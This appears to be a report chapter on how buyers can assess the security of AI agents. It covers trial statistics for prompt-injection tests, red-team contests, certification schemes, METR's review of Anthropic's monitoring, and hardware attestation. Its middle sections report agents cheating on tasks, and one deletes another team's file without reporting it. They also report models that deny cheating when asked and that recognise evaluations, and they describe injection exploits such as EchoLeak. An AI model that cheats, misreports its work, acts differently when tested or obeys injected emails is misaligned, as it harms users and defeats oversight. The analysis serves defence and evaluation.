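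Suppose a tester sends 300 hostile emails to a copy of the agent, checks the bank details after each one and finds no change. The calculation for the federal agency's 200 emails works for any number of trials *n*. If no attack succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the *p* that satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For 300 trials, this upper bound is about 1%, so 300 trials without a failure are just enough to support the claim of 99%. A claim of 99.99% would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If three of the 300 emails succeeded, the measured rate would be 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%.

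An attacker can send many emails at almost no cost, so even a 1% failure rate can be risky. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1% and 500 attempts, that chance is about 99%. If GPT-6 Sol's score means that 2.87% of indirect injections succeed, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in 24 attempts.

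These calculations assume that attempts are independent, and real attacks often aren't. The 300 emails might contain only 30 different ideas, each in ten wordings that succeed or fail together. The test would then be worth about 30 trials, and the upper bound would be nearly 10%. Dependence also changes the attacker's odds. If 1% of ideas always work and the rest never do, resending a failed email is useless, but an attacker who finds a working idea can use it against every customer with the same agent.

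Assessors need fewer of these calculations to check permissions. If ordinary software prevents the agent's account from editing bank details, the wording of a hostile email doesn't affect whether the edit goes through. An assessor can read the code and settings and try the forbidden edit by each route.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed set of test emails usually makes a filter look better than it is. A vendor that knows the set can adjust the filter until it blocks every email in the set, perhaps in good faith, since developers tend to improve whatever they measure. Published tests can also end up in a model's training data. A real attacker studies the filter, sees which emails it blocks and changes them, whereas the test emails stay the same.

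In October 2025 a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks, adapting their methods to each defence. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes an adaptive test of 14 models that isolates one variable at a time. Testers who don't do this cannot tell whether a good result comes from the vendor's filter or from the model behind it.

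Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps its test items private and collects new attacks through public contests. A new round aimed at agents offers $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Contest results depend heavily on who is attacking. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, participants broke a model's safeguards in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts, but 3,329 of the 4,508 participants never succeeded. A vendor could therefore get a clean result by hiring a weak tester.

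In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, attacks succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. Even at a 0.3% success rate, an attacker making 500 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The contests cover other kinds of misuse as well as prompt injection, so these rates do not directly measure the risk to an email agent.

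Some defences depend less on recognising an attack. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, uses ordinary code to control what untrusted text can influence, so rewording an email helps an attacker less. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a version for agents that pass work to each other. No attack succeeded on one benchmark, but on another, agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks on average than they did with safeguards applied to each agent separately. A vendor has to weigh the drop in completed tasks against the risk of attack, and a buyer should ask for both the attack success rate and the task completion rate.

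### Certificates written for AI

Most buyers will never run such tests, so they look for a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. To certify a vendor, an outside body checks that it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, a comparison by an audit firm, describes the standard as relatively high-level. The standard sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed against a product, so a vendor with a well-run process could still sell an agent that obeys the white-text email.

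The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme is more specific about controls. Its AI Controls Matrix assigns each control to one or more parties: the cloud provider, the model provider, the company that orchestrates the service, the application's vendor or the customer. This would help the wholesaler see that its own vendor cannot delete emails from the model supplier's servers.

At Level 1, a vendor answers a questionnaire about the matrix without an outside audit, as Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains. The vendor can also earn a badge through an automated check of its answers. Level 2 builds on a certificate for either ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001. On the ISO/IEC 42001 route, an outside body certifies the management system, but the vendor fills in the questionnaire itself. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level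 2* calls this an initial version, meant to meet an immediate need while better ways of assessing AI develop. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft and Zendesk the first holders of Level 2 in November 2025.

AIUC-1 is the only one of these schemes built around testing the agent with attacks. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and risks to society. Several of the wholesaler's safeguards match its requirements, which include outside testing against attacks, limits on unsafe tool use and logs of what the agent does. AIUC runs the technical tests, and an accredited auditor examines the vendor's policies and operations. BSI offers such an audit through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

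| Scheme | Who tests | What they examine | How often | What buyers can see | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body | How the vendor manages AI | Every three years, with yearly checks | The certificate and its scope | Vendor |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | Vendor, with an optional automated check | The vendor's own answers about controls | Vendor updates its answers yearly | An entry in a public registry | Vendor |
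| STAR for AI Level 2 | Certification body, plus the vendor's own answers | Management system and AI controls | Follows the ISO certificate | An entry in a public registry | Vendor |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC and an outside auditor | How the agent behaves under attack; the vendor's controls | Technical tests at least quarterly; renewal every year | The certificate; the full report only if the vendor shares it | Vendor |

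The STAR registry already includes agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Conversational AI* (April 2025) covers a product from Sierra, which makes customer service agents. It includes a Level 1 questionnaire of the kind cloud services use, with answers of yes, no or not applicable and space to explain them. The wholesaler could read such answers before speaking to a salesperson. But a "yes" about a control is a self-attestation, with the weaknesses seen in defence contractors' scores.

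ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1* lists ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, and Fin, Intercom's customer service agent, among the holders of AIUC-1. It also quotes the automation company UiPath describing tests of "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios". Those scenarios cover many risks, so the total is of limited use for judging how well an agent handles any one of them. If 200 of them involved prompt injection and the agent passed them all, the upper bound on its failure rate for prompt injection would be 1.5%, regardless of its results on the other 1,800.

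A buyer also needs to check the scope of an AIUC-1 certificate, because the vendor can choose which tools, data flows and uses it covers. A certificate for an agent that only answers questions would be of little use to the wholesaler, whose agent edits records. ElevenLabs, which holds an AIUC-1 certificate, also contributed to the standard's technical content. This is normal for an industry standard, but it gives a company some influence over the test it has to pass. The AICPA's certification for agents is still a pilot, and no results appear to be public.

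### Whether insurance makes the tester stricter

AIUC's founders argue that insurance solves the problem of vendors paying their own assessors. In Fortune (2025), co-founder Rune Kvist points to crash tests, which car insurers helped develop: "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing". In zeno.fm's podcast episode *AIUC-1*, AIUC and the audit firm Schellman argue that a tester has something to lose when a bad agent passes if its certificates lead to insurance, in this case through the Lloyd's of London market.

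The strength of this incentive depends on how much of a loss AIUC would bear. In a hypothetical case, AIUC earns $50,000 by certifying and insuring a doubtful agent that might cause a $1 million loss. If AIUC bore the whole loss, it would expect to profit only if the chance of the loss were below 5%. If other insurers bore 90% of it, AIUC would expect to profit at any chance below 50%. Concern for its reputation with those insurers would make AIUC more careful than these figures suggest, but a buyer cannot judge how much more careful without knowing who bears the losses.

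AIUC also writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, so if it tests strictly, it loses sales in more than one line of business. The vendor also chooses its auditor, which recreates the incentive behind fast and easy SOC 2 reports. AIUC's defenders reply in the podcast episode that an agent either passes thousands of simulated attacks or it doesn't, which leaves less room for a lenient auditor than a document review would. This is reasonable for the technical tests, provided AIUC does not lower the pass mark, but it applies less to the auditor's half of the work.

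If the policy covers a small buyer's loss, it may be worth more to that buyer than the certificate. The wholesaler should ask who would receive the payout if the agent paid a fraudster, and whether the policy excludes prompt injection.

### US standards for agents

Private schemes have had to set their own requirements partly because official standards for agents are still at an early stage. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: businesses adopt agents with confidence, agents act securely for their users, and agents work smoothly with one another.

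NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* relies on industry to write the standards, while NIST holds technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing ones. Its goals also include US dominance in AI. It does not appear to have produced a finished security standard for agents so far, so vendors cannot yet claim to meet one. A common definition of a successful attack would be a useful early step, because without one a buyer cannot compare two vendors that both claim to block 99% of attacks.

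### METR's review of Anthropic

Unlike a certificate, which records only a pass, an outside review can explain the assessor's doubts. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of a risk report by Anthropic, whose models many agents use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that misalignment, in which models act against their developer's intentions, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

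Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read a confidential version, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

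This is direct evidence that a vendor's published account of its safeguards can make them look better than its internal account does. It is a single case, and it concerns Anthropic's own monitoring rather than the controls in any product that uses its models. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report and did not test the monitoring themselves.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Still, a veto makes the published reviews hard to interpret, because readers would not see a review that a company had blocked. METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep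 it from competitors, but METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that they rested on material readers could not see. The same arrangement could suit agent vendors that refuse to publish their test results.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has only powers that Anthropic can withdraw. A bank, by contrast, cannot send its supervisors away. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties could not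 audit the company. METR's critical review, a month after Gyges's article, is some evidence that it can disagree with Anthropic in public, but not that it could make Anthropic change anything.

### What Gray Swan's cheating rates measure

Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026 to publish safety results for many developers' models in one place. One of its 17 benchmarks, on reward hacking, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

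Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so small differences between models mean little. One scenario in which a model always cheated would add four percentage points to its rate. That is more than the 3.3-point gap between Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which cheated in 4.1% of runs. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large for any single scenario to explain.

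The results matter to a buyer whose agent is told to stay within limits. An agent that often takes forbidden shortcuts might look for a way around an approval step, so the vendor should enforce that step in ordinary software. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that such cheating predicts worse behaviour when more is at stake. Anthropic research from August gives this some support. It found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

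But the benchmark includes no attacker, and it tests models rather than the products vendors build with them. A model that never cheats might still obey the white-text email. Even frequent cheating might do little harm if the agent's account can only read records. The rates also don't show whether the vendor keeps customers' data separate, logs every action or deletes emails. The wholesaler would do better to start with a separate Gray Swan benchmark that covers indirect prompt injection, once it knows which model its agent uses. Gray Swan sells security products and has published a prompt injection result for a model that uses one of them, Cygnet, so a buyer should treat that result as the company's own claim.

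Low rates on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). This is a good reason for the wholesaler to rely on logs that ordinary software writes rather than an agent's own summary of what it did.

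### When a result no longer applies

A test result applies only to the version tested. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon appeared in Gray Swan's tracker six days apart with cheating rates of 18.6% and 8.0%, so switching between models, even from the same company, can change an agent's behaviour considerably. AIUC repeats its tests and updates its standard every quarter, which would reveal a new weakness after about six weeks on average. A vendor could find weaknesses sooner by running the tests before each change of model. The next section covers how to prove which version was tested.

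A buyer's settings may differ from the tested ones. For example, a tester might examine an agent that can edit only delivery addresses, while a wholesaler that buys the agent gives it access to bank details. The wholesaler could then lose money even though the certificate is accurate. Testing the agent in an account with the wholesaler's settings would avoid this, but someone would have to pay for the extra test.

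Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not show that the model changed its behaviour as a result, and a prompt injection test differs from an alignment evaluation, but the error could be large. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of test emails as tests and resists all of those, while 5% of the attacks it takes for real ones succeed. The test would show a failure rate of 0.5%, compared with 5% among real customers.

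Testers can respond by building tests from real working material and comparing the results with records of what agents do for customers. They can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. This method may become less reliable, because AISI warns that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. Anthropic accepts in its risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Permissions enforced by ordinary software are much less exposed to this problem because they block forbidden actions whether or not the model suspects a test.

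### Outcomes for certified agents

No published data appear to show whether certified agents suffer fewer attacks or losses than similar uncertified agents. Certification does seem to change some products, not just identify vendors that were already careful. For example, ElevenLabs has described a customer's voice agent that earned AIUC-1 in four weeks, after extra testing and work to strengthen it, though ElevenLabs benefits from the certificate.

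AIUC's insurance claims could eventually provide better evidence if AIUC publishes the number of policies as well as the number of claims, which the insurer behind the Cyber Essentials figure has not done. A useful study would also need many agents. If 5% of uncertified agents led to a claim each year and certification halved that rate, researchers would need to follow about 900 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Far fewer than 900 agents appear to hold AIUC-1.

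## Cryptographic and hardware attestation

A test result applies to one version of an agent, and buyers usually have only the vendor's word that they are using that version. Cryptographic attestation can provide better evidence of how a vendor built a program or of which program a remote server is running.

### Signed build records

The wholesaler's stock-control program runs on its own server, so it can check each new version before installing it. Suppose the vendor builds the program on a hosted build platform, which fetches the source code and turns it into an installer. The platform can then sign a provenance record that names the source code, the build process and the hash of the installer. A program on the wholesaler's computer would check a new version in five steps:

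1. It computes the hash of the installer.
2. It verifies the signature on the record with the build platform's public key.
3. It compares the hash in the record with the one it computed.
4. It confirms that the wholesaler trusts this build platform.
5. It compares the source code location and build process in the record with those the vendor normally uses.

Step 3 fails if someone altered the installer after the build. Step 5 fails if an attacker used the same platform to build a malicious version from a different copy of the code. A buyer that skipped step 5 would accept the malicious version, because its signature is genuine.

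SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard that grades build records. According to SLSA's *Build*, Level 1 requires a record of how the vendor built the package, which mainly helps catch mistakes. Level 2 requires a hosted platform to sign the record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened platform to prevent tampering during the build.

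A related framework, in-toto, can cover every step from writing the code to delivering it. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of the files that went in and the files that came out. If someone swaps a file between code review and the build, the hashes no longer match. SLSA recommends in-toto's format for its own records, but in-toto's maintainers note on SLSA's blog that the framework also defines how to verify those records. Neither framework covers what a finished agent may do, so Dutta and Moharir treat in-toto as a complement to their record of an agent's authority.

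A developer can sign a model in much the same way, by hashing its files and signing the hashes. Safronov and colleagues also propose linking the signed hash of a model's weights to the signed hashes of its training data, training code and configuration. A company that runs a downloaded model could then detect that someone had replaced the weights. This doesn't help the wholesaler, whose agent uses a hosted model.

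### Whether build records have stopped attacks

No published study appears to count the attacks that build provenance records have stopped. The best example in their favour is an attack they could have stopped, on the JavaScript library Axios. According to AutoDoc Security Notes, a personal blog, attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of Axios by hand. Genuine versions had provenance records and the malicious ones did not, so a rule against installing versions without a record would have blocked the malicious ones. The same rule might have protected LiteLLM's users from the versions that attackers published with a stolen key, but only if LiteLLM's genuine releases had such records.

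An attack in May 2026 defeated build records. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of JavaScript tools. They had planted malicious code in a cache that TanStack's release process also used. When the release process loaded the cache, the code read a temporary credential from memory and used it to publish the packages.

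All 84 versions carried valid records that pointed to the correct source code and build process, so they would have passed all five steps. SLSA (2026) acknowledges that valid provenance did not protect users. The attackers interfered during the build, as the SolarWinds attackers had, and only Level 3 addresses that stage. A buyer could catch some of these attacks by having a second, independent platform build the same source code and comparing the results, but this works only if the software builds identically each time.

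The following month, according to Pico's *OIDC Provenance Didn't Save TanStack or Red Hat*, an attacker used a compromised GitHub account to republish 32 Red Hat packages with malware through the project's own build system. Agent developers were also victims in May. Borecraft (2026) lists about 65 affected UiPath packages, including the company's kits for building agents, although it is unclear whether those had valid records.

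Build records are worth requiring because they force an attacker to compromise the build process instead of just stealing a password. But a buyer should not treat a valid record as evidence that the code is harmless.

### How a server proves what it is running

The wholesaler's agent runs on the vendor's servers, so the wholesaler has no installer to check. Remote attestation can prove what a server is running. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is protected hardware that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the computer and from the computer's administrators.

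The buyer's computer sends the server a random number. The chip has already computed a hash of the code it loaded, called a measurement. It signs the measurement and the random number with a private key that never leaves the chip. The buyer's computer then checks that the signature traces back to the chip's maker and that the measurement matches a published value. The random number prevents the vendor from replaying an old answer after changing the software. Vendors can use existing formats for this. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), for example, combines such proof with records of what an agent did and builds on internet standards from 2023 and 2025.

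Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, performs these checks automatically. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, an iPhone encrypts each request so that only servers it has checked can read it. The servers delete the request after answering it. They have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging, so staff have no ordinary way to keep a copy. These controls support a promise about data retention much more strongly than Salesforce's agreements with its model providers do.

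A measurement is useful only if somebody outside the company knows what code it represents. Apple therefore lists the measurement of every production version in a public log, and iPhones send data only to servers whose measurements are listed there. The log is append-only, meaning that nobody can remove an entry without others noticing. If Apple gave one server a version that copies requests, it would have to log that version before iPhones would send data to the server, and outsiders could then see that another version existed. Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can examine it, but this may happen up to 90 days after the log entry. Until then, iPhones may send data to servers running a version that no outsider has examined.

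The security company Trail of Bits objected that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what attestation guarantees to users (Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024)). A customer who distrusts Apple gains less from a signature that depends on Apple's own chip. Apple has an unaffiliated observer monitor the checks on new servers, which helps somewhat.

In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres in a way that addresses more of this objection. The new servers handle the most demanding work, including AI that uses tools. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, components that could leak user data must be attested through at least two independent hardware vendors. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google developed open-source host software that outsiders can inspect. Apple still decides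 which software its devices trust, and it planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

Attested software can also have ordinary flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records a flaw in Private Cloud Compute that could have let an attacker in a privileged network position obtain sensitive information. A server running the flawed version would have passed attestation because Apple had approved that software. Apple has fixed the flaw. It paid $150,000 to the outside researcher who found it, according to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*.

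### Audits inside protected hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test a model while keeping the model secret from the auditor and the test secret from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the model to pass. Both send encrypted files to a trusted execution environment (TEE), which decrypts them, runs the test and publishes only the result. The chip signs a record that links the result to the hashes of the model and the test. When a customer later uses the model in a TEE, each reply can come with proof that the audited model produced it.

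The team tested this on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They had to compress the model to fit it into the protected memory, and they ran it on ordinary processors instead of the GPUs that AI services normally use.

| | In the TEE | On a GPU without protection |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Speed, tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
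| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The cost was about 48 times as high, but most of the difference came from not using a GPU. The TEE itself roughly doubled the cost compared with the same kind of processor without protection. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the total overhead to about five times.

Even at the prototype's prices, an audit that used a million tokens would cost only $58. Daily use is harder, because a customer who wants proof that each reply came from the audited model needs that model to run in a TEE all the time. At 1.84 tokens per second, a reply of 270 tokens (about 200 words) would take almost two and a half minutes. The prototype also tested a model without an agent's tools and permissions.

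### Proof that a filter ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan et al., 2026) addresses a claim closer to the wholesaler's concerns, that a vendor's agent uses the filter it advertises. The system puts an open-source filter and a program that controls the agent's inputs and outputs into a TEE. The chip measures both, and the vendor then loads its own agent, which stays secret. For each reply, the chip signs the measurement together with a hash of the request and the reply, so the customer can verify that the measured filter was in place when the agent produced that reply.

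The team built the system for OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud and tested whether it detected tampering. Verification failed, as it should, in all 10 trials with changed filter code, all 100 with an altered signed record and all 100 with an altered reply. These trials were basic checks that the design works as intended and did not include attacks by skilled outsiders.

The filter and the agent took 34% longer on average in the TEE, and each proof added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much, roughly 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, which adds about $1,600 per server over a year. For an agent that costs $24,000 a year, the proof would add less than 7%, not counting the cost of engineers' time.

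Jin and colleagues warn vendors not to advertise proof that a filter ran as proof of safety. One of their filters, which looks for unsafe content, missed 46% of the unsafe examples in their test. If a prompt injection filter did equally badly, 46 of every 100 hostile emails would get through, each with a valid proof that the filter had checked it. A dishonest vendor could also study the open-source filter and design its agent to evade it.

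### What protected hardware leaves open

In Jin's design, the chip measures the filter but not the agent, which includes the system prompt. The wholesaler's vendor could therefore remove the sentence about ignoring requests in emails without changing the measurement. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulation that compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions before each run. But these checks are unsigned, and the simulation does not recheck other agents that a request reaches later.

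An agent can also do harm while running exactly the code its vendor promised. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data without the user doing anything. A TEE would have attested the vulnerable software correctly and then run it. TEEs protect an agent mainly against people who control the servers, such as a dishonest administrator, while a prompt injection like EchoLeak arrives through the agent's normal input.

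The protection also ends where the agent calls an outside service. Jin's agents sent their requests to a language model on another company's servers. The wholesaler's agent would do the same, and its customer records may be in yet another company's database. A proof could show that the agent sent the right request, but not what the outside service did with it.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tries to cover behaviour as well as code. Its system, designed for agents on supercomputers, attests whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it was authorised to do. A similar system for the wholesaler might flag a change of bank details when the agent was authorised only to update a delivery address. Someone would still have to define each job's permitted actions correctly.

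Researchers have extracted secrets from TEEs by observing side effects such as timing, and have defeated some protections by interfering with the processor or its memory. Manufacturers have fixed some of these flaws with firmware updates. Because attestation measurements cover firmware, a buyer can refuse servers that lack a fix. However, Intel and AMD generally do not promise that their TEEs will prevent attacks that require physical access to the memory. Apple says it does not rely on TEEs alone against side-channel attacks, and its hardware ledger and request routing make it harder to target a particular user.

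A buyer therefore still has to trust the chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the server. Both research teams used Amazon's system, in which Amazon makes the chip and controls the server. That is reasonable if the agent's vendor only rents servers from Amazon, but less reassuring if Amazon also sells the agent. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' hardware so that buyers can choose which result to trust, but a flaw in any one of them could then leak the model or the test.

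### What the wholesaler's vendor could prove

The table applies when the vendor runs its agent in a TEE and someone independent has read the measured code. If the code is secret, an assessor could read it in confidence and sign a statement of what that version does.

| Safeguard | What attestation could prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent's code blocks the forbidden actions | Whether another account or tool allows them |
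| Human approval | The code waits for approval before it sends a change of bank details | Whether the employee looked carefully, or the database accepts changes by another route |
| Prompt injection defences | A particular filter checked each email | How many attacks the filter misses |
| Isolation | The code gives each customer a separate protected environment | What a hijacked agent can do with its own customer's data |
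| Logging | The approved logging code is running, and nobody has altered its signed entries | Events that the code does not record |
| Data retention limits | The model supplier's servers run code that keeps no emails | Copies made outside the protected servers |

The claim about the filter would be the easiest to prove, since Jin and colleagues have released their code and the extra server cost is modest. The claim about data retention would be the most valuable to prove, because the wholesaler has no way to check it now. Apple has shown that a large company can support such a claim, but it had to design its whole service to do so. The agent's vendor could not do this alone, because the emails go to its model supplier. Anthropic published a technical report on this kind of protected processing in June 2025. The report shows that at least one supplier is interested, but it is not a service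 that customers can verify.

Frequent updates would add to the cost of assessment, because every change to the measured code produces a new measurement that the assessor's earlier statement doesn't cover. A vendor could limit this by putting the code that enforces permissions, approval and logging in a small, separate component that rarely changes, even when the rest of the agent does.

Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% of organisations used protected hardware in production and 57% were testing it. But they found no broadly established system that combines the pieces for agents in everyday use, and it is unclear whether any vendor of enterprise agents gives customers this kind of proof. A buyer told that an agent uses "confidential computing" should ask which code the chip measures, who has examined that code and how the buyer's own computer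 can check the signature.
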